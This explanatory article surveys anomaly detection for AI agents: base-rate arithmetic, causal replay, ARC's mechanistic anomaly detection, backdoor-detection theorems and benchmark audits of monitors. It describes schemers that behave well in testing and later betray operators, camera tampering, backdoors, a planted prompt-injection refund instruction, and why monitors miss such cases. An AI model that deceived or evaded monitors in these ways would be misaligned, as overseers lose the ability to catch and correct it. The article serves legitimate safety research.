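# Anomaly detection in AI agents: flagging wrong behaviour without explaining it

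## What it means to flag behaviour without explaining it

Anomaly detection is the search for cases in data that do not fit expected behaviour. Banks use it to find stolen credit cards, hospitals to find irregular heartbeats, and network operators to find break-ins. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, traces the statistical study of outliers to the nineteenth century.

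Developers now apply the same methods to AI agents. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that works towards a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. An agent that handles expense claims might open a claim, look up the employee, compare the receipt with company policy and issue a payment. A trajectory is the ordered record of one such run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and their results. *TrajAD* (2026), a framework for finding anomalies in trajectories, divides each step into the agent's thought, its action and the observation it receives. A detector can flag a trajectory that looks unlike the rest, even if nobody knows why the agent acted as it did. It is less clear how far anyone can rely on such a flag, and whether it ever justifies containment, meaning any step, from a pause to a shutdown, that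 limits an agent's ability to do harm before the cause is known.

The idea comes from computer security. In "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning started from the hypothesis that a break-in shows up as abnormal use of the system. Her model kept a statistical profile of each user's normal activity, compared new log entries with the profile and reported departures from it. With this approach, an administrator did not have to know in advance which weakness an intruder would exploit.

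A later branch of this work, which is a close precursor of agent monitoring, examines sequences of system calls. These are the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Chandola and colleagues report that one operating system, SunOS 4.1x, has 183 such calls. Malicious and ordinary programs use the same calls, so they differ in which calls occur together. An agent's trajectory has much the same form, since the agent calls a limited set of tools in varying order.

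### The basic detector

A detector learns what is typical from reference data, the examples that its builders treat as normal. It gives each new case an anomaly score, a number that measures how far the case departs from the reference data, and flags the case if the score passes a threshold the builders have chosen. The flag marks the case as anomalous but does not identify the cause. It becomes an alarm when the system delivers it to a person who must respond.

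Builders often use reference data that contain only normal cases, because examples of every kind of bad behaviour are hard to collect. Chandola and colleagues give the example of spacecraft, where an anomaly would be an accident that is not easy to model. Builders can also use unlabelled records and assume that anomalies are rare among them, but the detector produces many false alarms if that assumption is false. A third option is to create bad examples, as *TrajAD* does by altering a correct trajectory and completing the run from there. A detector trained on such examples may learn only the faults its builders anticipated, whereas Denning's approach was appealing because it did not require anyone to anticipate them.

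Suppose a company's expense agent makes 12 tool calls a session on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3. A simple anomaly score is the number of calls minus 12, divided by 3, and the company sets the threshold at 3. On Monday the agent makes 30 calls in a session. The score is (30 - 12)/3 = 6, so the detector flags the session, though a sales team may have come back from a trade fair and filed all its claims at once. On Tuesday the agent pays a forged invoice in a session of 11 calls. The score is (11 - 12)/3 = -0.33, so the detector doesn't flag it.

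Changing the threshold would not fix this. To catch Tuesday's session, the company would have to set it below -0.33, and if call counts follow a bell curve, the detector would then flag about 63% of all sessions. Flagging unusually short sessions as well would not help, because 11 calls is almost exactly the average.

A detector measures whether behaviour is unusual, which is different from whether it is wrong. Whether a session is unusual depends on the reference data. If a few months of trade fairs were added to the data, a session of 30 calls would become normal. What the company and the law permit determines whether a payment is wrong. Users of a detector rely on unusual and wrong behaviour coinciding, which they sometimes do, but Chandola and colleagues list two persistent reasons why they may not. People who act maliciously adapt until their actions look normal, so a detector can miss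 wrong behaviour. Normal behaviour also changes over time, so a detector can flag unusual behaviour that is acceptable. Such a change between the reference data and the cases met in use is called distribution shift. For an agent, a new model version or a new tool would be enough to cause it.

### Measuring how well a detector works

To measure how often unusual and wrong behaviour coincide, evaluators need test cases that someone has already labelled as bad or harmless. For example, if 10 of 100 sessions are fraudulent and 90 are harmless, a detector might flag 17 sessions, of which 8 are fraudulent and 9 are harmless.

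| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of bad cases that the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that the detector flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are bad | 8 of 17, or 47% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.59 |

Readers often confuse precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that are flagged. Here the false-positive rate is 10%, but more than half of the flags are mistaken because harmless sessions outnumber fraudulent ones. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad, and the 10% base rate assumed here is generous. F1, which combines precision and recall, also depends on the base rate.

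All of these figures also change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the expense agent has two fraudulent sessions, of 18 and 11 calls, which score 2 and -0.33, and three harmless ones, of 30, 12 and 9 calls, which score 6, 0 and -1. The fraudulent session scores higher in three of the six possible pairs of one fraudulent and one harmless session, so the AUROC is 3/6 = 0.5, and the count of tool calls is no better than chance at finding fraud. A detector with a high AUROC may still not be useful, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than people could review.

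### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The expense detector fails partly because it only counts calls. Chandola and colleagues distinguish three types of anomaly, and a count can reveal only the simplest.

A point anomaly is a single case that stands out from all the others, such as a card purchase far larger than the cardholder normally makes. The session of 30 calls is a point anomaly, and so is a $90,000 reimbursement in a firm whose claims rarely exceed $500.

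A contextual anomaly is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. In the survey's example, a shopper spends $100 a week except at Christmas, when the bill reaches $1,000, so a $1,000 bill in July is anomalous. For an agent, the obvious context is the task. Exporting the whole payroll table is routine during the annual audit but very odd when the task is to reimburse a taxi fare. To flag this, a detector needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions, and the detector's builders have to decide in advance what counts as context.

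A collective anomaly is a group of events that are anomalous together but not individually. Chandola and colleagues describe a log in which a buffer overflow (an input too large for the memory set aside for it) is followed by a remote login and a file transfer. Each event also occurs elsewhere in the log without being anomalous, but the sequence is typical of an attacker who breaks in and copies data out. An expense agent could produce a collective anomaly by changing a supplier's bank details, paying the supplier and changing the details back, even though staff do each of these things every week.

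*Trajectory Guard* (2026) shows that this choice affects detection. It first treated bad trajectories as point anomalies. It converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, averaged the embeddings over the trajectory and ran standard outlier tests on the averages. F1 stayed below 0.70 because one bad step barely changes the average of many good ones. Comparing the trajectory with the task instead raised F1 to about 0.82. That version still ignored the order of the steps, which is where a collective anomaly lies, and it handled trajectories in different formats badly.

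A detector that takes in more of the trajectory can narrow the gap between unusual and wrong behaviour, but cannot close it. If a forged invoice looks like an ordinary one, and the agent pays it in the ordinary way when asked, the session is normal at every level of description.

### Why it fired, why the agent acted, and whether it did harm

Someone who receives an alarm will have three questions: why the detector fired, why the agent acted as it did, and whether the act was harmful. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others. For example, according to Chandola and colleagues, an anomalous medical record can come from a sick patient, a faulty instrument or a typing error, and the outlier test gives the same output for all of them.

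A statistical outlier test shows why the detector fired. For a simple score, that explanation is complete: the agent made 30 calls, against an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. The test doesn't show why the agent made 30 calls or whether anyone lost money. With embeddings, even the reason for the flag is harder to understand, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic but the numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name.

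A fixed rule, such as a ban on payments above $5,000 without a manager's approval, also makes clear why it fired. It settles whether the act was forbidden, because whoever wrote the rule decided that beforehand. It doesn't show why the agent made the payment or whether the payment did harm, since the manager may have agreed to it by telephone.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and decides whether it is acceptable. It is the only one of the three that addresses harm directly, because it considers who received the money and what for. It might catch the forged invoice if the record contains signs of the forgery. Its verdict can be mistaken, but a person can check it. The judge can also give a written reason, which reads like an answer to all three questions.

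The reason a judge gives is weak evidence of why it reached its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had LLM judges compare pairs of summaries from a set of 1,000, some written by older extraction programs and some by LLMs. They kept the texts fixed and varied only the labels, which were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced with an impressive but uninformative badge. The judges' explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. The effect was much smaller when judges had to write down their evidence, with cited passages, before scoring. The study used summaries rather than trajectories, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain, but trajectories contain many comparable labels, such as a field that marks a supplier as approved.

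Written reasons are also incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates how LLMs explain denied requests, summarises earlier findings that models leave out hints they used and, like people, name only some of the causes. It adds that when a request is denied on several independent grounds, fixing only the one the explanation cites still leaves the request denied. A judge that flags a payment for a missing receipt might have flagged it anyway because the payee was unknown.

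The judge is even less able to tell why the agent acted, because it has only the record. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A detector might well flag the refund call, but that call follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Models have had difficulty locating this step by reading the record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), LLMs that read the logs of failed runs did better than random guessing at naming the responsible agent and step, but Shah puts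 the best accuracy for the exact step on that benchmark at only about 14%, a 2025 baseline.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own choices do, on average, help to predict what they will do. But for about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two small open-weight models, every model that used the explanation to make a prediction got it wrong. An investigator has no obvious way to tell from the text alone which explanations those are.

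Establishing a cause requires an intervention. Shah's method returns the agent to its exact state before a given step, has it choose again and runs the session to the end. It does this many times and compares how often the bad outcome recurs. Redrawing an early choice also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step seems to matter too. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a similar test and counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success. *DeFA* (2026) instead has an LLM read the record and judge whether a correction would have rescued the run.

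Shah validated replay only on small artificial cases with a known cause. The method does not cover tools with real side effects, so an investigator would need a simulated payment system to replay a refund that has already gone out. A successful replay identifies the decisive step but not what inside the model produced the decision. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines that internal process and flags outputs that the model produces in an unusual way, without requiring a person to understand the process.

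## The theory: recognising an unusual cause without understanding it

The session with the forged invoice looked ordinary in every record the company kept, but the model's internal computation may have been unusual. If the model had recognised the forgery and paid the invoice anyway, some part of that computation probably differed from what happens during an honest payment. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such differences, but it would find none of this kind if the forgery had fooled the model too.

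The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the method in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information a model holds internally when people cannot check that information themselves. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) compares the method with mechanistic interpretability, which also studies how a network's parts produce its behaviour but aims for an explanation people can understand.

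### A diamond in a vault

ARC's example is a vault that holds a diamond. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner uses these predictions to choose a plan for guarding the vault. One plan keeps the diamond safe, while another lets a robber take it and tampers with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there. The predicted pictures are the same for both plans, so the owner cannot use them to choose between the two.

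The detector starts from reference data in which the diamond appears on camera and is always really there. In these cases, the model's predictions show a regularity: millions of pixels form the same diamond from every angle in every frame. Something in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, must produce this regularity. ARC calls that cause the normal reason. In a model that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new case, the detector tests whether the same reason accounts for the picture.

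Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but not for the normal reason, because the arrangement of atoms has changed. According to ARC, the normal reason does not apply even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave identical atoms behind. The detector can flag the swap even though nobody anticipated it.

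### The formal version

Let f be a function that runs the AI model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the reference data, f(x) varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x\*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x\*) - E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the reference data, since the rest must come from something new.

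For example, suppose a model scores expense claims from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.6, and gives a new claim 0.9. If a matching receipt and a small amount account for 0.28 of the 0.3 difference, little is left to explain. If they account for only 0.05, the other 0.25 comes from a process that didn't matter before, and the detector flags the claim. The detector can flag a claim even when its score is ordinary. A missing receipt might lower a claim's score by 0.3, as it normally does, while a new process raises it by 0.3, leaving it at exactly 0.6.

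This is different from asking whether x\* is an outlier. ARC points out that a model can handle an innocent input abnormally and an odd input normally. Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, discussed examples of both in a 2023 interview with Filan. A model that adds two numbers larger than any in its training data, using the same algorithm as before, is behaving normally. Filan's example of the opposite case was an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training ended on day 40, part of the explanation for its good behaviour is that the check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, and Xu would want the detector to flag this even if nobody could tell what the AI was about to do.

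A large model will usually have many reasons for the same output, and a few bad ones may be present in the reference data. To allow for this, ARC's procedure has the builders choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of the output due to bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 - ε of the output on the reference data might then be the complete set of good ones, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. With ε at 1%, a set can leave out a reason that accounts for 0.5% of the output, so the detector flags any new case that depends on that reason alone.

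The rule is deliberately cautious, and it can fail badly. If normal behaviour has 200 equally common reasons, each accounts for only 0.5% of it, so the detector flags everything. ARC describes the same problem with a billion reasons and considers it manageable. The builders could make ε smaller, or have the AI choose plans whose mix of reasons is closer to normal.

### Why researchers test with backdoors

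To test a detector, researchers need a model that produces similar outputs by different mechanisms, and they need to know which mechanism produced each output. A backdoor meets both needs. It is a hidden modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost all others. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs activate it, and they can plant one even in a very small model.

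A backdoor detector sees the triggering input as well as the model, and only has to recognise the attack. ARC expects this to be far easier than searching a model for a backdoor without seeing the trigger. It also regards backdoors as more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. One of its more natural examples is a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model hasn't learned the fact or because it has inferred that the character wouldn't know it. Tests on language models have had mixed results, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks.

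### Explanations that nobody has to read

The proposal depends on a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. Requiring a proof would be too demanding, since nobody expects to prove from a complex model's weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. ARC instead wants to use heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to make this kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

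In Xu's example from the Filan interview, the vault has two sensors, a camera and a scale. In the reference data, each reports a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, but both do so in 50%. A heuristic argument explains the extra 25 percentage points by adding a connection between the sensors, which is that both respond to the same diamond. Unlike a proof, the argument is provisional, because adding another connection could change the estimate again.

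A computer could store a very large number of such connections and check new inputs against them without anyone reading them. Neyman's short talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how. The detector would first find features of the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) that explain why the model does well on the reference data. A feature might be the product of three activations. The detector would then use these features to predict how well the model does on the new input. If the model does well but the features don't predict it, the detector would flag the case.

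Neyman prefers this to an ordinary outlier test on the activations for two reasons. An ordinary test gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, although some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that show up only in combinations of activations.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Explanations of a model trained on real data also have to take some facts as given. For example, the model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper reason. But an explanation that took as given that the model behaves well when asked to would be useless for safety, because a deceptive model could behave well in tests too. ARC has not yet found a principled way to decide which facts an explanation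 may take as given.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on a narrower problem. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of its researchers that does not speak for the whole organisation, reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights. This is more efficient than running the network on a sample of inputs. However, the result holds on average across networks with random weights, and training gives weights a structure that random ones lack. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that structure. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* likewise describes ARC's current goal as making predictions at least as accurate as those from sampling.

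Mechanistic anomaly detection is now a minor part of this work and is mostly on hold. The later ARC account lists it last among five ingredients of a plan for aligning powerful AI, and marks it "(Optional)". According to the account, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone offered serious evidence for it, although many of the author's colleagues still think it possible. Xu had already told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was to get nothing from the approach.

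### Harmless novelty and familiar betrayal

Even with a good definition of "explanation", the detector might not separate harmful cases from harmless ones. A former ARC researcher gives the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. Nanobots never appeared in the reference data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The diamond is safe, but the AI protected it in an entirely new way. It is hard to see how a detector could treat this defence as normal and camera tampering as abnormal.

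ARC's original proposal concedes that, in a simpler case where the reference data contain no attempted robberies, the detector may flag a clever defence just as it would flag tampering. The former researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations. They cannot settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

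In the interview with Filan, Xu also considers the easier case of no distribution shift. If a million reference cases contain no betrayal, the detector can flag every mechanism that is absent from them, and Xu expects a false-positive rate of roughly one in a million. That is right for any single rare mechanism, but there may be many, and their false-positive rates add up. Suppose a tenth of harmless cases come from 100,000 rare mechanisms, each with a probability of one in a million. About 37% of these mechanisms would not appear in a million reference cases, so the detector would flag about 3.7% of harmless cases. Ten times as much data would reduce this to a few in a million, but only if the distribution stayed the same.

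The opposite mistake would be to miss a betrayal because its cause is familiar. A schemer is a model that behaves well during testing so that it can pursue other aims later. It does whatever best serves those aims at every stage, so when it turns on its operators, it may be acting for the same reason as before. The reference data may also contain small, unnoticed acts of sabotage by the model, so even the bad behaviour would not be entirely new.

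ARC hopes that a more detailed description would show that a betrayal changes the schemer's decision to answer honestly, which stays fixed during training while only its beliefs about the world vary. Xu's answer to the day-50 example similarly breaks "the AI behaves well" down into the check and what follows from it. But, as Xu acknowledges, a detector that flags every change in something previously constant would also flag a model trained before 2024 the first time it saw a 2024 date. The description has to be detailed enough to reveal the change in the schemer's decision without making the detector flag every new date, and nobody has shown that such a level of detail exists.

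Another idea is to define an anomaly by comparison with a trusted model. Suppose this model is slow but can solve the same tasks as a faster, untrusted model. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector must find these cases without running the slow model.

This clarifies the question, but the former ARC researcher doubts that it makes detection easier. The detector would have to match parts of one model's reasoning with parts of the other's. A fast chess network and a search through every line of play often choose the same move, yet it is hard to imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which steps of the search. The same problem arises if the slow model reasons at length in text or consults the web.

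### Does incomplete tampering give itself away?

ARC's proposal for telling a novel defence from tampering relies on several sensors that all respond to the same fact. For an expense agent, these might be the bank's record of a payment and the supplier's confirmation. In Xu's account, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", which is that it is in the room, but it may be in the room "for any reason", including that a wall or a swarm of nanobots protected it.

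Xu illustrates the idea with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Pulling the first three together builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth makes the other report one. The cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond is to pull levers 4 and 5, which costs $2 and lets the robber take the diamond.

The test removes part of the explanation for the sensor readings and checks whether the rest still accounts for their agreement. A simplified version removes some of the actions. Without lever 5, one sensor reports a diamond and the other doesn't. This suggests tampering, because an incomplete defence would leave the sensors in agreement. For example, without one of the first three levers there is no wall, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors report the loss.

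The first two rows below are Xu's example. The other two adapt objections from the former ARC researcher.

| Plan | With the whole plan | With part of it removed | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Diamond safe, both sensors report it | Diamond gone, both report the loss | Correctly accepted |
| Fake each sensor | Diamond gone, both report it as safe | Sensors disagree | Correctly flagged |
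| Have someone else fake both | Diamond gone, both report it as safe | Diamond gone, both report the loss | Tampering missed |
| Build a wall and shield each sensor from a robber who also tampers | Diamond safe, both sensors report it | Without the wall and one shield, sensors disagree | Honest plan flagged |

ARC has a possible reply to the third case. An explanation of the readings must include the steps by which the other person fakes each sensor, and the detector could remove one of them. But the explanation would have to cover events far outside the model. ARC recognises the fourth case as a weakness and has no solution.

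The basic difficulty is that ARC has not worked out how to remove part of an explanation in a real network. A lesser problem is the number of subsets to search. Five actions have 2^5 = 32 subsets, but 40 actions have about 1.1 trillion, so the detector would need an efficient way to search them.

### Formal limits on detection

Simpler detectors also have mathematical limits. Many estimate the probability density of normal data, meaning how closely cases cluster around each point, and flag points where the density is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this method can fail even when the estimate is perfect, because density depends on how the data are represented.

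For example, suppose 20% of an agent's payments are spread evenly between $1 and $10, and 80% between $100 and $1,000. The density per dollar is 0.2/9 = 0.022 in the lower range and 0.8/900 = 0.00089 in the upper one, so large payments look 25 times as unusual as small ones. If the builders record the base-10 logarithm of each payment instead, each range has a width of 1 and the average densities are 0.2 and 0.8, so small payments look four times as unusual as large ones. The payments are the same in both cases, and anyone can convert one record into the other without losing information.

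Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of representation can give every point almost any chosen density. They also prove that such a change can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution. The proofs apply to continuous data, including embeddings and activations. They don't transfer directly to text, though choices such as how to divide text into units raise a similar problem.

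Density-based detection can still work if the representation suits the task, but builders cannot tell from the data alone whether it does. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such assumptions explicit. One way is to divide the density of normal data by that of a second, background distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the representation, but builders have to guess what anomalies look like to choose the background.

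Other theorems address whether a learner can find a reliable detection rule from normal examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one setting where normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, a learner can succeed only if its candidate rules include every conceivable rule, except perhaps the one that calls everything abnormal, and practical learners consider far fewer rules than that.

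Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires a single sample size to be enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learnability, which allows the size to vary with the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. The weaker guarantee is less useful to a company with a new agent, because the company may not know in advance how much reference data it needs.

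The most relevant theorems for ARC's proposal are about backdoors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks an input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
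4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is max(1/2, 1 - Θ(VC × ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, VC × ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the guaranteed chance may be no better than 1/2. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game because the altered function has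 to handle the trigger differently from almost all other inputs.

Real detectors have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently, a defender can also detect backdoors in those functions efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, detection takes about as long as running the tree once. But for polynomial-size circuits, which include practical neural networks, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient detector can reliably do much better than guessing.

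This worst-case result shows that some circuits can contain a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, but ordinary training may never produce such a circuit. ARC still takes the possibility seriously in a later account. If someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, standard analysis of the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to follow the training process and record structure as it forms.

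The favourable results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it freely, defence would be impossible. *MAD Agenda*, an outline of open problems in the field, suggests studying a version in which the attacker chooses the trigger but must satisfy a condition that is hard to check. That would be closer to the case of a capable agent, which might try to make its behaviour look ordinary.

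## The arithmetic of rare events and false alarms

When bad sessions are rare, a detector can separate them from harmless ones quite well and still produce flags that are nearly all mistaken. This applies to any kind of detector, whether it tests a model's internal activity or simply counts tool calls.

### From recall to precision

Suppose an agent runs N sessions. The detector correctly flags N × base rate × recall of them and wrongly flags N × (1 - base rate) × false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves a form of Bayes' rule:

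precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 - base rate))

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, 10 of which are bad. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 9 of the bad sessions and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 9/10,009, or about 0.09%, so reviewers would have to open about 1,100 flagged sessions to find one bad one.

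Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 10 bad sessions would raise the detector's precision only to 0.1%. To reach 50% precision while catching 9 of the 10, it could raise no more than 9 false flags a day. That requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 1,100 times lower than 1%.

A flag still multiplies the odds that a session is bad by recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 90, so the odds rise from 1:99,999 to about 1:1,111. That may be enough to decide which sessions to examine more closely, but someone who stopped an agent at every flag would almost always be wrong.

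The base rate also depends on what the company wants to catch. Loops and mishandled tool errors may be common enough that a 1% false-positive rate is tolerable. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer, and nobody knows its base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) therefore treats precision as a property of the pool of cases a detector works on, so precision measured on one pool does not apply to another.

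### Experience from computer security

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, so this rate means about one false alarm a day. At 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected people to stop caring about them.

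He then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors in his review all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known patterns of attack came close to the requirement, but Axelsson doubted that their results would hold in practice. In the largest test, which researchers ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection fell sharply on new attacks while false alarms did not rise. He suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A detector built on too narrow a definition of normal traffic would do well in such a test, then raise false alarms in use when harmless traffic changed. Axelsson could not check this because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. He acknowledged that his own base rate was also an assumption.

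Ten years later, anomaly detectors based on machine learning were still rare in working networks, despite a large research literature. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave five reasons:

- Errors are expensive. An analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and a missed attack can do great damage, whereas an online shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book.
- Good training data are scarce, especially examples of attacks. Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them.
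- Ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless traffic is often unusual.
- There is a "semantic gap" between a report that something is abnormal and what an operator needs to know, which is what it means for the network.
- Sound evaluation is difficult, partly because realistic public data are hard to obtain.

These reasons apply at least as strongly to agents. An expense agent's trajectories vary with every request, and a flag without an explanation leaves the operator to work out what the anomaly means, which is the semantic gap.

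### How good test scores can mislead

The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reflect this problem. A very useful detector and a nearly useless one can also have the same AUROC. Suppose one detector scores 90% of bad sessions above every harmless session and the other 10% below every harmless session. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of bad sessions without any false flags. A second detector scores every bad session above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it cannot catch any bad session without flagging 10% of the harmless ones. At the company with a million sessions, that means 100,000 false flags a day and a precision of 0.01%.

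F1 depends on the base rate, so a detector's F1 on a balanced test set is weak evidence of how well it will work in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' trajectories. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each mixed test set (45.5% for *Trajectory Guard*), and no evaluation varied that share.

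Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in something they read, such as an email. One detector, a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent called and features such as the length of the trajectory, had a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19% on synthetic trajectories. Its AUROC was 0.879, and is the same in every row below. Abbasi and colleagues report the precision at base rates of 2% and 0.1%, and the other values follow from the formula.

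| Base rate | Precision | F1 | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 0.14 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.008 | 249 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.00008 | about 25,000 |

The study also includes a real case of two detectors with nearly the same AUROC but very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues took AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks an LLM judge whether each action serves the user's request, and ran it with two models on recorded runs from the benchmark AgentDojo. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under the prompt's own decision rule, the false-positive rate was 17.3% with Llama and 3.8% with Claude, so at a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude. Claude's 32% is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because there were only 392 harmless runs. On the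 synthetic trajectories, Claude's precision was only 5.4%.

Precision also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. The simple statistical model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless trajectories but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless ones that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. To estimate precision, a company that knew its base rate would still need to know how many of its harmless sessions look suspicious.

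A more cautious evaluation, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), tests whether monitors can predict from the early steps of a trajectory that it will end in an unethical act. It recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests among user queries. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for the rate at which agents misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad trajectories and has a precision of at least 70%. No model tested met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed 14% of bad trajectories with a precision of 35%, and GPT-5.4 missed 31% with a precision of 100%.

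A detector with 100% precision on a benchmark can still have a false-positive rate above zero. If it raises no false flags on n harmless sessions, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A benchmark of 1,000 trajectories therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false flags a day for the company with a million daily sessions. To show that a detector's rate is below 9 in a million, an evaluator would need about 333,000 harmless sessions without a false flag.

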